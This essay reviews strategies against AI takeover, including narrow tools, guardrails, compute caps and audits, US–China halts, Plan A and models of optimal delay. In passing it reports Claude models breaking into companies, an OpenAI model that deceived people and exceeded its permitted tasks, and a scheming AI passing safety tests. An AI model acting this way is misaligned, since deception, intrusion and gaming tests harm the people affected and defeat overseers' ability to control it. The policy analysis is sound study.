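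These experiments show that developers cannot assume that training a model on one task will affect only that task. The model already contains a great deal of knowledge about people and how they behave, and narrow training can change how it uses all of that knowledge. The experiments used harmful examples, so they do not show that training a model on tax law will make it malicious. The damage also seems fairly easy to repair once someone notices it.

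A general model given one job keeps its other abilities. The Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 were pursuing a bounded assignment, which limited their goal but not the abilities they could use to reach it.

### Can anyone check the boundary?

An inspector could fairly easily check a system trained from scratch for one purpose. For example, the inspector could confirm from a model's training data that it was trained only on protein sequences and structures, with nothing about computer networks or human psychology. Such systems can also be small. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about 1/100,000 of the computing power that went into GPT-4. A compute cap could therefore leave a lot of room for narrow systems, but if training efficiency kept improving tenfold a year, a model like GPT-4 could be trained with AlphaFold's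 computing power in about five years.

Some jobs that sound narrow don't suit such a small system. Aguirre points out that driving a car reliably, for example, takes extensive knowledge of the world.

It is much harder to check that a general model is only used to answer questions. A short program that carries out the model's advice may be enough to turn it into an agent, and anyone with a copy of the weights can write one. The restriction would therefore hold only if the model stayed on secure servers and its operator watched for people using it as an agent.

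Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely an answer or action is to lead to harm and blocks it if the probability is too high. They add that the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. It also has to assess whole plans. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and an agent takes 100 actions that each have an independent 0.9% chance. Every action passes, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 60%. LawZero intends the guardrail to examine an agent's history as well as its latest action, which should help if the agent's operator uses the guardrail.

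### What would people have to give up?

The best specialised systems have been very useful. AlphaFold predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Specialised weather models now often beat conventional forecasts and need far less computing power to run. Pushmeet Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes how Google DeepMind uses AI on "root node" problems, the bottlenecks to progress in a science. A narrow system does well on such a problem if there is plenty of data and a clear way to score the answers.

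In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and one solution took three days. A year later, general models from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the time limit for human contestants. By 2026, general models were solving research problems that had been open for decades.

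General models are less consistent in other sciences. At an OpenAI forum, Gabriel Manso, a doctoral student at MIT, presented a test that turns recent papers into new questions and checks both a model's answers and its reasoning. Across 260 papers in seven fields, GPT-5.5's performance varied widely by field, and it did better in quantum physics than in general relativity. AI has also achieved less so far in autonomous research than in mathematics. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that carries out research from idea to paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025, a real achievement but hardly comparable to AlphaFold.

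The benefits lost on a narrow path therefore depend on which version people choose. A ban on all powerful general models would sacrifice most of the recent progress in mathematics. A ban on making them autonomous would sacrifice less, because a general model can propose a proof and a simple proof checker can verify it, so nobody has to trust the model. Similarly, in DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), general language models suggest changes to a program, and an automatic test selects the changes that improve it. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. The system is powerful, but its task is limited to improving whatever the test measures.

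Narrow systems would fall furthest short of general AI in work that nobody can reduce to a series of questions with checkable answers, such as running a long software project. Even there, general agents would not always deliver the benefits much sooner. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. A narrow system that designed it instantly would save two years, and a general agent could save more only by also speeding up the trials.

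Aguirre thinks that "we may lose surprisingly little" by building only tools, although he admits that cures for diseases would take longer. Carlsmith, in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, guesses that the trade-offs will "bite harder" than proponents of strategies like Aguirre's tend to hope. But he also thinks there may be many ways to build less agentic or more short-sighted systems, and that these could in principle provide many of the same benefits.

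Carlsmith is probably right about the trade-offs. General agents can do much more now than when Aguirre made his case in March 2025, so people would lose considerably more by giving them up. Aguirre's best reply is that most of the benefits would only be delayed, since people could still build general agents once they knew how to do it safely, whereas nobody could undo a takeover. That reply is strong if the restriction is temporary and safety research continues in the meantime. It is weaker if nobody ever learns to build them safely, because people would then lose some of the benefits forever. Even that may be worth it, but it is a much larger sacrifice than the one Aguirre describes.

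Giving up agents also puts a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals do not do the same. If one company builds only tools while its rivals sell agents that finish the same work five times as fast, it will lose customers and the world will get dangerous agents anyway. Narrow systems could help defend against those agents, for example by finding software flaws before the agents do, but they would not stop anyone from building them. Relying on narrow systems can therefore prevent takeover only if very few developers are able and willing to build agents.

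## What would a slowdown require, alone or together?

Every fallback discussed so far leaves careless rivals free to build something more dangerous. A slowdown could solve that problem if all the leading developers took part. A single developer can also slow down on its own, but the benefit then depends largely on what its rivals do.

### Slowing down alone

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for one developer to slow down. It can burn a lead, which means using its head start over competitors to work on safety. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Its managers might choose to drop out because they refuse to endanger everyone even if somebody else will, or because they want to reduce the pressure on others to race. They could then put more staff and computing power into safety research and publish the results.

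A developer that slows down only until its rivals catch up gives up relatively little, but leads are short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. A company that is three months ahead and pauses for six will be three months behind when it resumes.

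A developer can drop out of the race for as long as it likes, but that doesn't stop anyone else. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), thought dropping out was a bad choice for a company more careful than its rivals. For example, if the chance of things going well is 80% when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and 60% when someone else does, Anthropic's leaving the race lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

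That calculation assumes Anthropic would win. If it has only a one-in-three chance of being first, staying in the race gives ⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 60%, or about 67%. Its presence might also make its rivals hurry. If hurrying lowers their chance of getting things right from 60% to 50%, staying gives 60%, the same as leaving.

Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to its competitors, which he calls a race to the top, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into the race to build more capable AI as well as the race to the top, and that the standards it aims for are still far too low. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic spreads good practices or how much it accelerates the field, so a company that wants to stay in the race can easily choose estimates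 that justify doing so.

### Why six weeks became two or three days

Amodei also announced in his essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to safety-related projects.

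The AI Futures Project estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though its forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The gap is so large because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks testing algorithms, preparing better data and improving existing models. The January run can use whatever they find, so it should produce a better model than a run that started in November. What Anthropic mainly loses is the new model's help with further research. If that model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late costs 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. (The 6% is only an illustration, and the AI Futures Project's model is much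 more detailed.)

A developer that delays pretraining can still use its chips for post-training. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a point in its normal cycle where it would do this anyway. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, delaying pretraining does not delay the most important step.

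The six weeks are still useful, because they give Anthropic more time to secure its computers before it has a more dangerous model that someone could steal. Moving 100 people away from capabilities work should also slow the research.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This promise sounds smaller but may achieve more. The AI Futures Project expects that if the company kept this up while AI took over its research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Each wait delays the point at which a new model can help build a better one.

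Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60–90 days for all frontier companies. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his proposal would provide far less time than that.

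OpenAI delayed a product rather than a training run. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

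This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes cancel a launch because of a bad test result. But a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so cancelling a release does not necessarily slow development much. OpenAI also kept its place among the leaders. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

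### Slowing a whole industry

Many people at frontier AI companies want someone to slow all of the companies at once. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of their employees wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. Amodei made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already publicly opposed the idea.

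A public agreement to slow down doesn't constrain a company until somebody specifies what it has to give up and checks that it has done so. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that each company uses to make AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this purpose and 19% for serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. The cap would slow progress far more than a delay in pretraining would, because it applies to experiments, data preparation and AI systems doing research as well as large training runs.

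To show that it is staying under the cap, each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it used. The company would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, publish the totals and let an independent auditor verify them. Sorting is hard because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean would count all such work as capabilities research, which closes a loophole but also restricts some useful safety work.

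A determined company could still cheat. In the fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic audits are not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% might be using 21%. That would be a lot of cheating, but 21% is still only about a third of the 64% in the example.

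Almost any other slowdown would need similar audits. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that a company can evade most rules by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. To enforce even the 14-day wait, an auditor has to know which model was helping the researchers and which chips it was running on.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to train models that predict text better than a certain standard until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen and colleagues support this but point out that a developer could game it. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice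 that trick but might miss a subtler one. Researchers would also keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force, so a company that broke the agreement could quickly reach the level it would have reached without the limit.

Governments could impose such rules on companies that would never agree to them. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic that this could work within one country. States already regulate aviation and nuclear power, and he thinks a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those industries do. A neutral third party would have to certify the case before the company could legally proceed. But national rules do not bind companies in other countries.

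### Why this need not be a prisoner's dilemma

Carlsmith shows that an AI race may be easier to avoid than the common comparison to a prisoner's dilemma suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, countries A and B can each rush to build superintelligence or wait. From A's point of view, the risk of extinction is 50% if A builds it first, 60% if B does, and 10% if both wait.

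Let extinction be worth 0 to A, a surviving world that A leads be worth 1, and a world that the two countries shape together be worth *m*. If B waits, A gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by rushing and 0.9*m* by waiting, so waiting is better for A if *m* is above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A's leaders can reach this conclusion without being generous or trusting a treaty, as long as they think sharing the future is worth a bit more than half as much as leading it.

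The answer changes if B rushes. Let *r* be the value to A of a surviving world that B leads. If A waits, it gets 0.4*r*. If A also rushes and has an even chance of winning, it gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4*r*, or 0.25 + 0.2*r*. That is more than 0.4*r* unless A values B's world considerably more than its own, so A should rush too. With *r* at 0.5 and *m* halfway between *r* and 1, at 0.75, the values for A are as follows.

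| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| **A rushes** | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If B sees the situation the same way, this is a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best for each if the other does too, but a hunter who expects to be abandoned should go for a hare. Similarly, A and B each do best by waiting if the other waits and rushing if the other rushes. A government that insists its rival will never cooperate may therefore bring about the race it predicts.

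How much trust A needs depends on how bad it considers B's world. With the values in the table, A should wait if it thinks B is at least about 46% likely to wait. If A considers B's world much worse (*r* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.6), that threshold rises to about 84%. Waiting together is still A's best outcome, but A would give up very little by rushing when B waits and lose a lot by waiting when B rushes. Governments with little trust in each other would need very good verification to reach 84%.

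The result also fails if waiting does not make AI much safer. If the risk of extinction is still 40% when both countries wait, *m* has to be above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If *m* is too low, the game can become a true prisoner's dilemma. With *r* at 0 and *m* at 0.5, A gets 0.45 if both countries wait and only 0.25 if both rush, but whatever B does, A still does better by rushing.

Carlsmith's greatest worry about the comparison is that some leaders may not believe in the danger. A leader who thinks the risk is 5% whatever anyone does will always prefer to rush, and won't want an agreement under which everyone waits. A joint slowdown also gets harder as more countries and companies are involved. If five rivals each wait with an independent probability of 90%, the chance that all five wait is 59%.

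### A halt with no end date

An agreement would have to give each side good reason to believe that the other is waiting. The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would do this by stopping progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training by the number of operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without either. Developers have already trained models above the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

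A modern AI chip has an effective speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100 chips would take almost four months to perform 10²⁴ operations. The coalition would therefore have to find fairly small groups of chips. Intelligence agencies and police would check sales records and electricity use for signs of them, carry out inspections at short notice and encourage insiders to report violations. The coalition would move the chips it found to monitored facilities and check whether people were using them to run existing models or train new ones.

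Better algorithms would gradually weaken this limit, as they would any compute cap, so the draft also bans research that could lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find banned research, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

The coalition could withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to join or broke the rules, or impose sanctions and visa bans on them. If necessary, it would disrupt a dangerous project directly. That threat is believable against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. The agreement between those two would therefore depend mostly on both wanting it to continue.

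Scher and colleagues insist on a worldwide agreement because a smaller one would not last. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a US–China halt. They admit that their proposed halt would cost industry a great deal, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

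### Continuing under a shared ceiling

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the main scenario in *AI 2040* (published in July 2026), starts with much the same control over chips but then lets AI development continue. In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States offers China a deal, and China accepts because it fears the same dangers and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They then trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centres where each side can station auditors.

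In the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. Companies keep training and selling models that people everywhere can use. In the mid-2030s, both countries pause AI development at the level of the most brilliant humans and rely on AI control to contain these systems while using them to work on alignment. They give AI ultimate authority over matters such as nuclear weapons only when they are very confident that it is aligned, which happens around 2040 in the scenario.

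| | Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Plan A (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Continues below a shared ceiling that rises |
| Research | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence | Open to the public, with limits on algorithmic progress |
| Chips | In monitored facilities, mainly running existing models | In audited data centres, with much more compute every year |
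| Who decides | A council led by the US and China | National regulators that the other side can check |
| Position of a covert project | It may become the most advanced in the world | It has to compete with much larger legal projects |

Research transparency is meant to stop a company or government from secretly using a breakthrough, and it lets outsiders judge whether AI is safe enough for the ceiling to rise. But it also gives a covert project access to everyone else's ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance, as the United States has long done with military radar. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

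Neither policy would preserve the deal if someone found a way to build superintelligence on a few chips. If researchers published the method, anyone could use it. If only the two governments knew the method, each could run the system secretly, and inspectors in large data centres would not detect it. Both agreements depend on dangerous AI continuing to need a lot of compute, which is uncertain for the same reasons that weaken any compute cap.

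Plan A also requires far more decisions than a halt. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half of a deal, because it explains in detail how to make compute visible but has no procedures for making decisions. This omission is serious because American regulators might think a new model is safe enough to raise the ceiling while Chinese regulators think the evidence is poor. Someone would have to settle the matter, and whichever side is better placed to profit from the next models would have a reason to read the evidence favourably. A halt has a simpler default, since it can stay in force until both sides agree to lift it.

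### Finding the chips that someone hides

Large data centres are the easiest thing to verify, because they can use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could require their owners to declare. The initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. According to Alexander, the technology would take another one or two years to develop.

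Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly finds that countries have workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A government might let foreign auditors into a commercial data centre but refuse to let them examine its drones.

The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips under Plan A, and assumes that each side hides the rest. How much the hidden chips matter depends on how much compute everyone else has. In Plan A, legal compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033, so the hidden chips' share of the total falls from 1.5% to about 0.015%. A covert project can copy published algorithms but would still lack compute, and the AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive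 advantage.

Under a complete halt, a secret project using the same hidden chips would have no legal competitor. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 100,000 chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours and perform more than 800 times that many in 100 days. The cheating government would still need good researchers who could keep quiet for years. Even so, a successful cheat would gain much more under a halt than under Plan A, so a halt needs better inspections.

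### What happens if a deal collapses

A deal may also end without secret cheating. Alexander notes that the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before they collapsed over Ukraine, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives Plan A about a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, equivalent to a constant risk of just over 6% a year.

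Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that if the deal collapsed, the world could be in more danger than if nobody had made it. Plan A holds back software from about 2030, but the stock of chips keeps growing. Compute reaches about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore run about 25 (5²) times as fast if it began in 2033 rather than 2030, and about 600 (5⁴) times as fast if it began in 2040. What would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

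People could do almost nothing to correct a mistake in that time. Each country might also break the deal first, knowing that a rival who did so could overwhelm it within days. The risk is particularly high before the countries have solved alignment, because they would restart the race with the same problem and far more compute.

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's way of enforcing a slowdown deal as mutually assured compute destruction. Each side's newest data centres would be located where the other could destroy them, so a country that broke the deal would lose the advantage it hoped to gain. This might deter a government from leaving, but it would be much less useful if deterrence failed. To return to 2030 levels of compute, the two sides would have to destroy 99% of their chips in 2033, or 99.99% in 2040. If 10% survived in 2033,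 an intelligence explosion would still be five times as fast as it would have been without the deal.

A halt would leave a breakaway country less to exploit, because both software and training would have stood still. But Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, and if factories kept making chips for that, unused compute would accumulate under a halt too. Governments could avoid this by limiting chip production. One contributor to *AI 2040* prefers a version of Plan A that heavily restricts the supply of chips but lets algorithms improve, which in many scenarios might buy 15–30 years. A breakaway country would then have much less unused compute, but covert projects would also get the better algorithms.

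I think Davidson's criticism is a better argument against Plan A's rapid growth in compute than against a deal. The extra chips help legal projects stay ahead of covert ones, but they make it far more dangerous if the deal collapses, which the AI Futures Project thinks is about as likely as not within ten years. It also considers a longer halt a serious alternative that might be better than Plan A.

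### Concentrated power and authoritarian rivals

Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that it tends to concentrate power. A total ban on AI research would need few judgements, but if safety research continues, somebody has to decide which projects are safe, who may run them and when the restraint can end. Whoever decides could favour their own companies or keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Carlsmith doubts that a body with the powers of a world government would be desirable even if it made misalignment much less likely.

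Plan A spreads power more widely than a single global project would, because each country regulates its own companies and the public can see the research and use the models. But the United States and China would supervise most of the world's AI chips and confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that they monitor. Other countries would get a share of the benefits without a real vote. The draft halt starts with a council of two governments. Scher and colleagues concede that it could help authoritarians, though they think the present race is more likely to. That is plausible, since a race may also end with one company or government controlling a superintelligence that nobody can inspect.

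The other common fear is that democracies would slow down and authoritarian states would not. Amodei gives this as a reason for rejecting a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He wants to slow AI down while keeping export controls on chips. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that a country might halt progress and later resume it from a worse position.

The United States may have more room to slow down than its 6–12 month lead suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies used only 15% of it for capabilities research, they would still be using 1.35 times China's entire supply. But if four companies split that 15% equally, each would have only about a third of China's total, while China could pool its chips in one national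 project. If only America imposed a strict cap, it could therefore lose its lead unless its companies also cooperated.

An American slowdown would also slow China to some extent. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown would leave them with less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This makes a moderate American slowdown safer than the size of the American lead alone implies. The effect would not justify a pause of many years, because China has capable researchers of its own and would eventually be able to advance without copying.

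### Where the two governments stand

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly committed to a slowdown. According to Parekh, both passed on Amodei's September appeal. That month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help prevent misunderstandings, but it would not limit what either country builds or let anyone inspect a data centre.

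The American government has shown that it can act against AI companies at home. According to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. In September it agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. These auditors could help with a slowdown if they gained the right to check how companies use their chips. But so far the commitments are voluntary and concern oversight, and a company can satisfy an auditor while developing AI as fast as it likes.

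Plan A gives itself only a 3–15% chance of happening, according to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The essay argues that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain that both sides have an incentive to keep. Carlsmith's example partly answers this, because in a stag hunt each side wants to keep the bargain as long as it expects the other to. But the two governments would first have to believe that the danger is real and be able to check on each other, and neither condition holds yet.

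Some of the people who wrote Plan A now think it may be better to start with American regulation and extend it to other countries later. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and kept racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The advantage of this plan is that America can start it without a treaty. But the pause has to be short, because America uses up its lead while it negotiates.

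## How long a delay is worth having, and what should it be used for?

Even a slowdown that everyone obeys has downsides. If a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, some people it would have saved will die during the delay. Humanity also stays exposed for longer to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that such an AI might help prevent. Safety research during the delay makes the launch less risky, but probably by less each year as researchers run out of easy improvements, so eventually another year of waiting does more harm than good.

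### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient, but so could the disease while the patient waits for a better surgeon. His model counts only the interests of people alive now.

Bostrom assumes the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. Suppose people had to choose between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one, and the launch had a probability x of killing everyone. They would live longer on average by launching if 1,400 × (1 − x) is more than 40, which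 is true for any x below about 97%.

This result depends heavily on superintelligence stopping ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

People can delay the launch until it is safer. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, so each has a 1-in-40 chance, or 2.5%, of dying in any year before the launch. Someone who dies that year misses out on a long life only if the launch would have gone well. If the risk from AI is p, the chance of missing out this way is therefore about 2.5% × (1 − p) for each year of waiting. Waiting a year is worthwhile if that year's safety work lowers p by more than that.

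For example, suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. At a risk of 50%, waiting another year removes about 5 percentage points of risk and causes a loss equivalent to about 1.25 points, so people should wait. Once the risk is down to 19%, the reduction and the loss are both about 2 points, so they should launch.

The middle columns of this table give Bostrom's best delays for three starting risks. The last column follows from the same rule and gives the risk at which people should stop waiting.

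| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 99% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

A very high starting risk adds little to the optimal delay if safety work goes quickly. When the risk halves every year, people who start at 99% should wait only a year longer than people who start at 50%, because one year cuts the risk from 99% to about 50%. Very slow progress can also favour an early launch. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, people who face a 50% risk gain half a percentage point by waiting a year and lose more than one, so under the model they should launch at once.

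Sixteen years is a long delay, though. Bostrom's case for waiting only months or a few years relies more on a detailed version of the model, in which safety progress is fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system. In one scenario, safety work removes 70% of the remaining risk per year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year and 5% per year for the five years after that. A starting risk of 50% falls to about 35%, then 26%, then 20%. The best pause is 1.3 years, because the next five years would lower the risk by only about six percentage points.

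With the same preferences but steady progress of 10% a year, the best pause would be 8.4 years. Bostrom's advice to pause only briefly therefore depends a lot on an early burst of progress that nobody has yet observed.

He also adds safety tests to the model, so that people launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, if people start out unsure how dangerous the system is, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. But the model assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often, and a scheming AI that recognised the tests would pass them, so people would launch it early.

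Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The label partly fits, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI sooner so that the period of fast safety progress starts earlier, but he also wants a pause before full deployment. He tells readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that a full answer would have to consider much that he leaves out.

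### Carlsmith's break-even sum

Carlsmith thinks the 2.5% yearly risk of death that Bostrom uses is much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most people die towards the end of that time, so a constant 2.5% greatly exaggerates how many would die during a short delay.

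This correction makes a big difference. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, putting 0.75% into Bostrom's first model raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. (The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people alive today would be older by then and would die at a higher rate.)

Carlsmith also thinks ignoring future people is a glaring moral omission. There could be a vast number of them, so if they count, the main downside of a delay is the risk that something other than AI destroys humanity's future first. He puts that risk at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

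Suppose a safe superintelligence would remove both risks. Waiting a year then gives people alive today a 0.75% + 0.1% = 0.85% chance of missing out, but exposes humanity's long-term future to only the 0.1% risk. Another year is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.85 percentage points, counting only people alive today, or 0.1 points, counting only the long-term future. About 60 million people die during a year's delay, while cutting the risk of extinction by one point saves 80 million people on average.

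Carlsmith thinks safety research could quite easily beat this threshold for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. The next table shows how long this would last if the risk from AI started at 20%. The table includes Bostrom's adjustment for the chance that the launch would have failed anyway.

| What happens during the delay | Years worth waiting for people alive today | Years worth waiting for humanity's future |
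|---|---|---|
| Safety work halves the AI risk each year | 4 | 7 |
| Safety work removes a tenth of it each year | 9 | 29 |
| Safety work removes a hundredth of it each year | 0 | 79 |
| It removes a tenth, but other existential risks rise to 1% a year | 3 | 8 |

When safety progress slows to a hundredth a year, an immediate launch is better for people alive today, because they would be more likely to die waiting than to benefit from the extra safety. But future generations lose so little from a year's delay that even very slow progress justifies waiting. Nobody could count on sustaining a delay for 79 years, so in practice its length would depend on how long governments and companies could maintain it.

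The last row concerns Carlsmith's biggest doubt about long delays. AI that falls short of superintelligence might make biological weapons much easier to build, and a safe superintelligence might be the best defence, which would make waiting more dangerous. But the calculation should count only the danger that a superintelligence would remove, and Carlsmith would not be surprised if the years after its launch were dangerous too.

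Waiting could also do less harm if people used weaker AI to cure diseases or defend against pandemics. In Bostrom's detailed scenario, with a starting risk of 80%, cutting everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old extends the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years, while doubling the death rate shortens it to 2.6 years.

Even if we give future generations full weight, it can make sense to launch an AI before anyone has proved that it is safe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which considers humanity as a whole, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. Carlsmith similarly warns against requiring a formal proof of safety before ending a pause, because the proof might take longer than the delay is worth.

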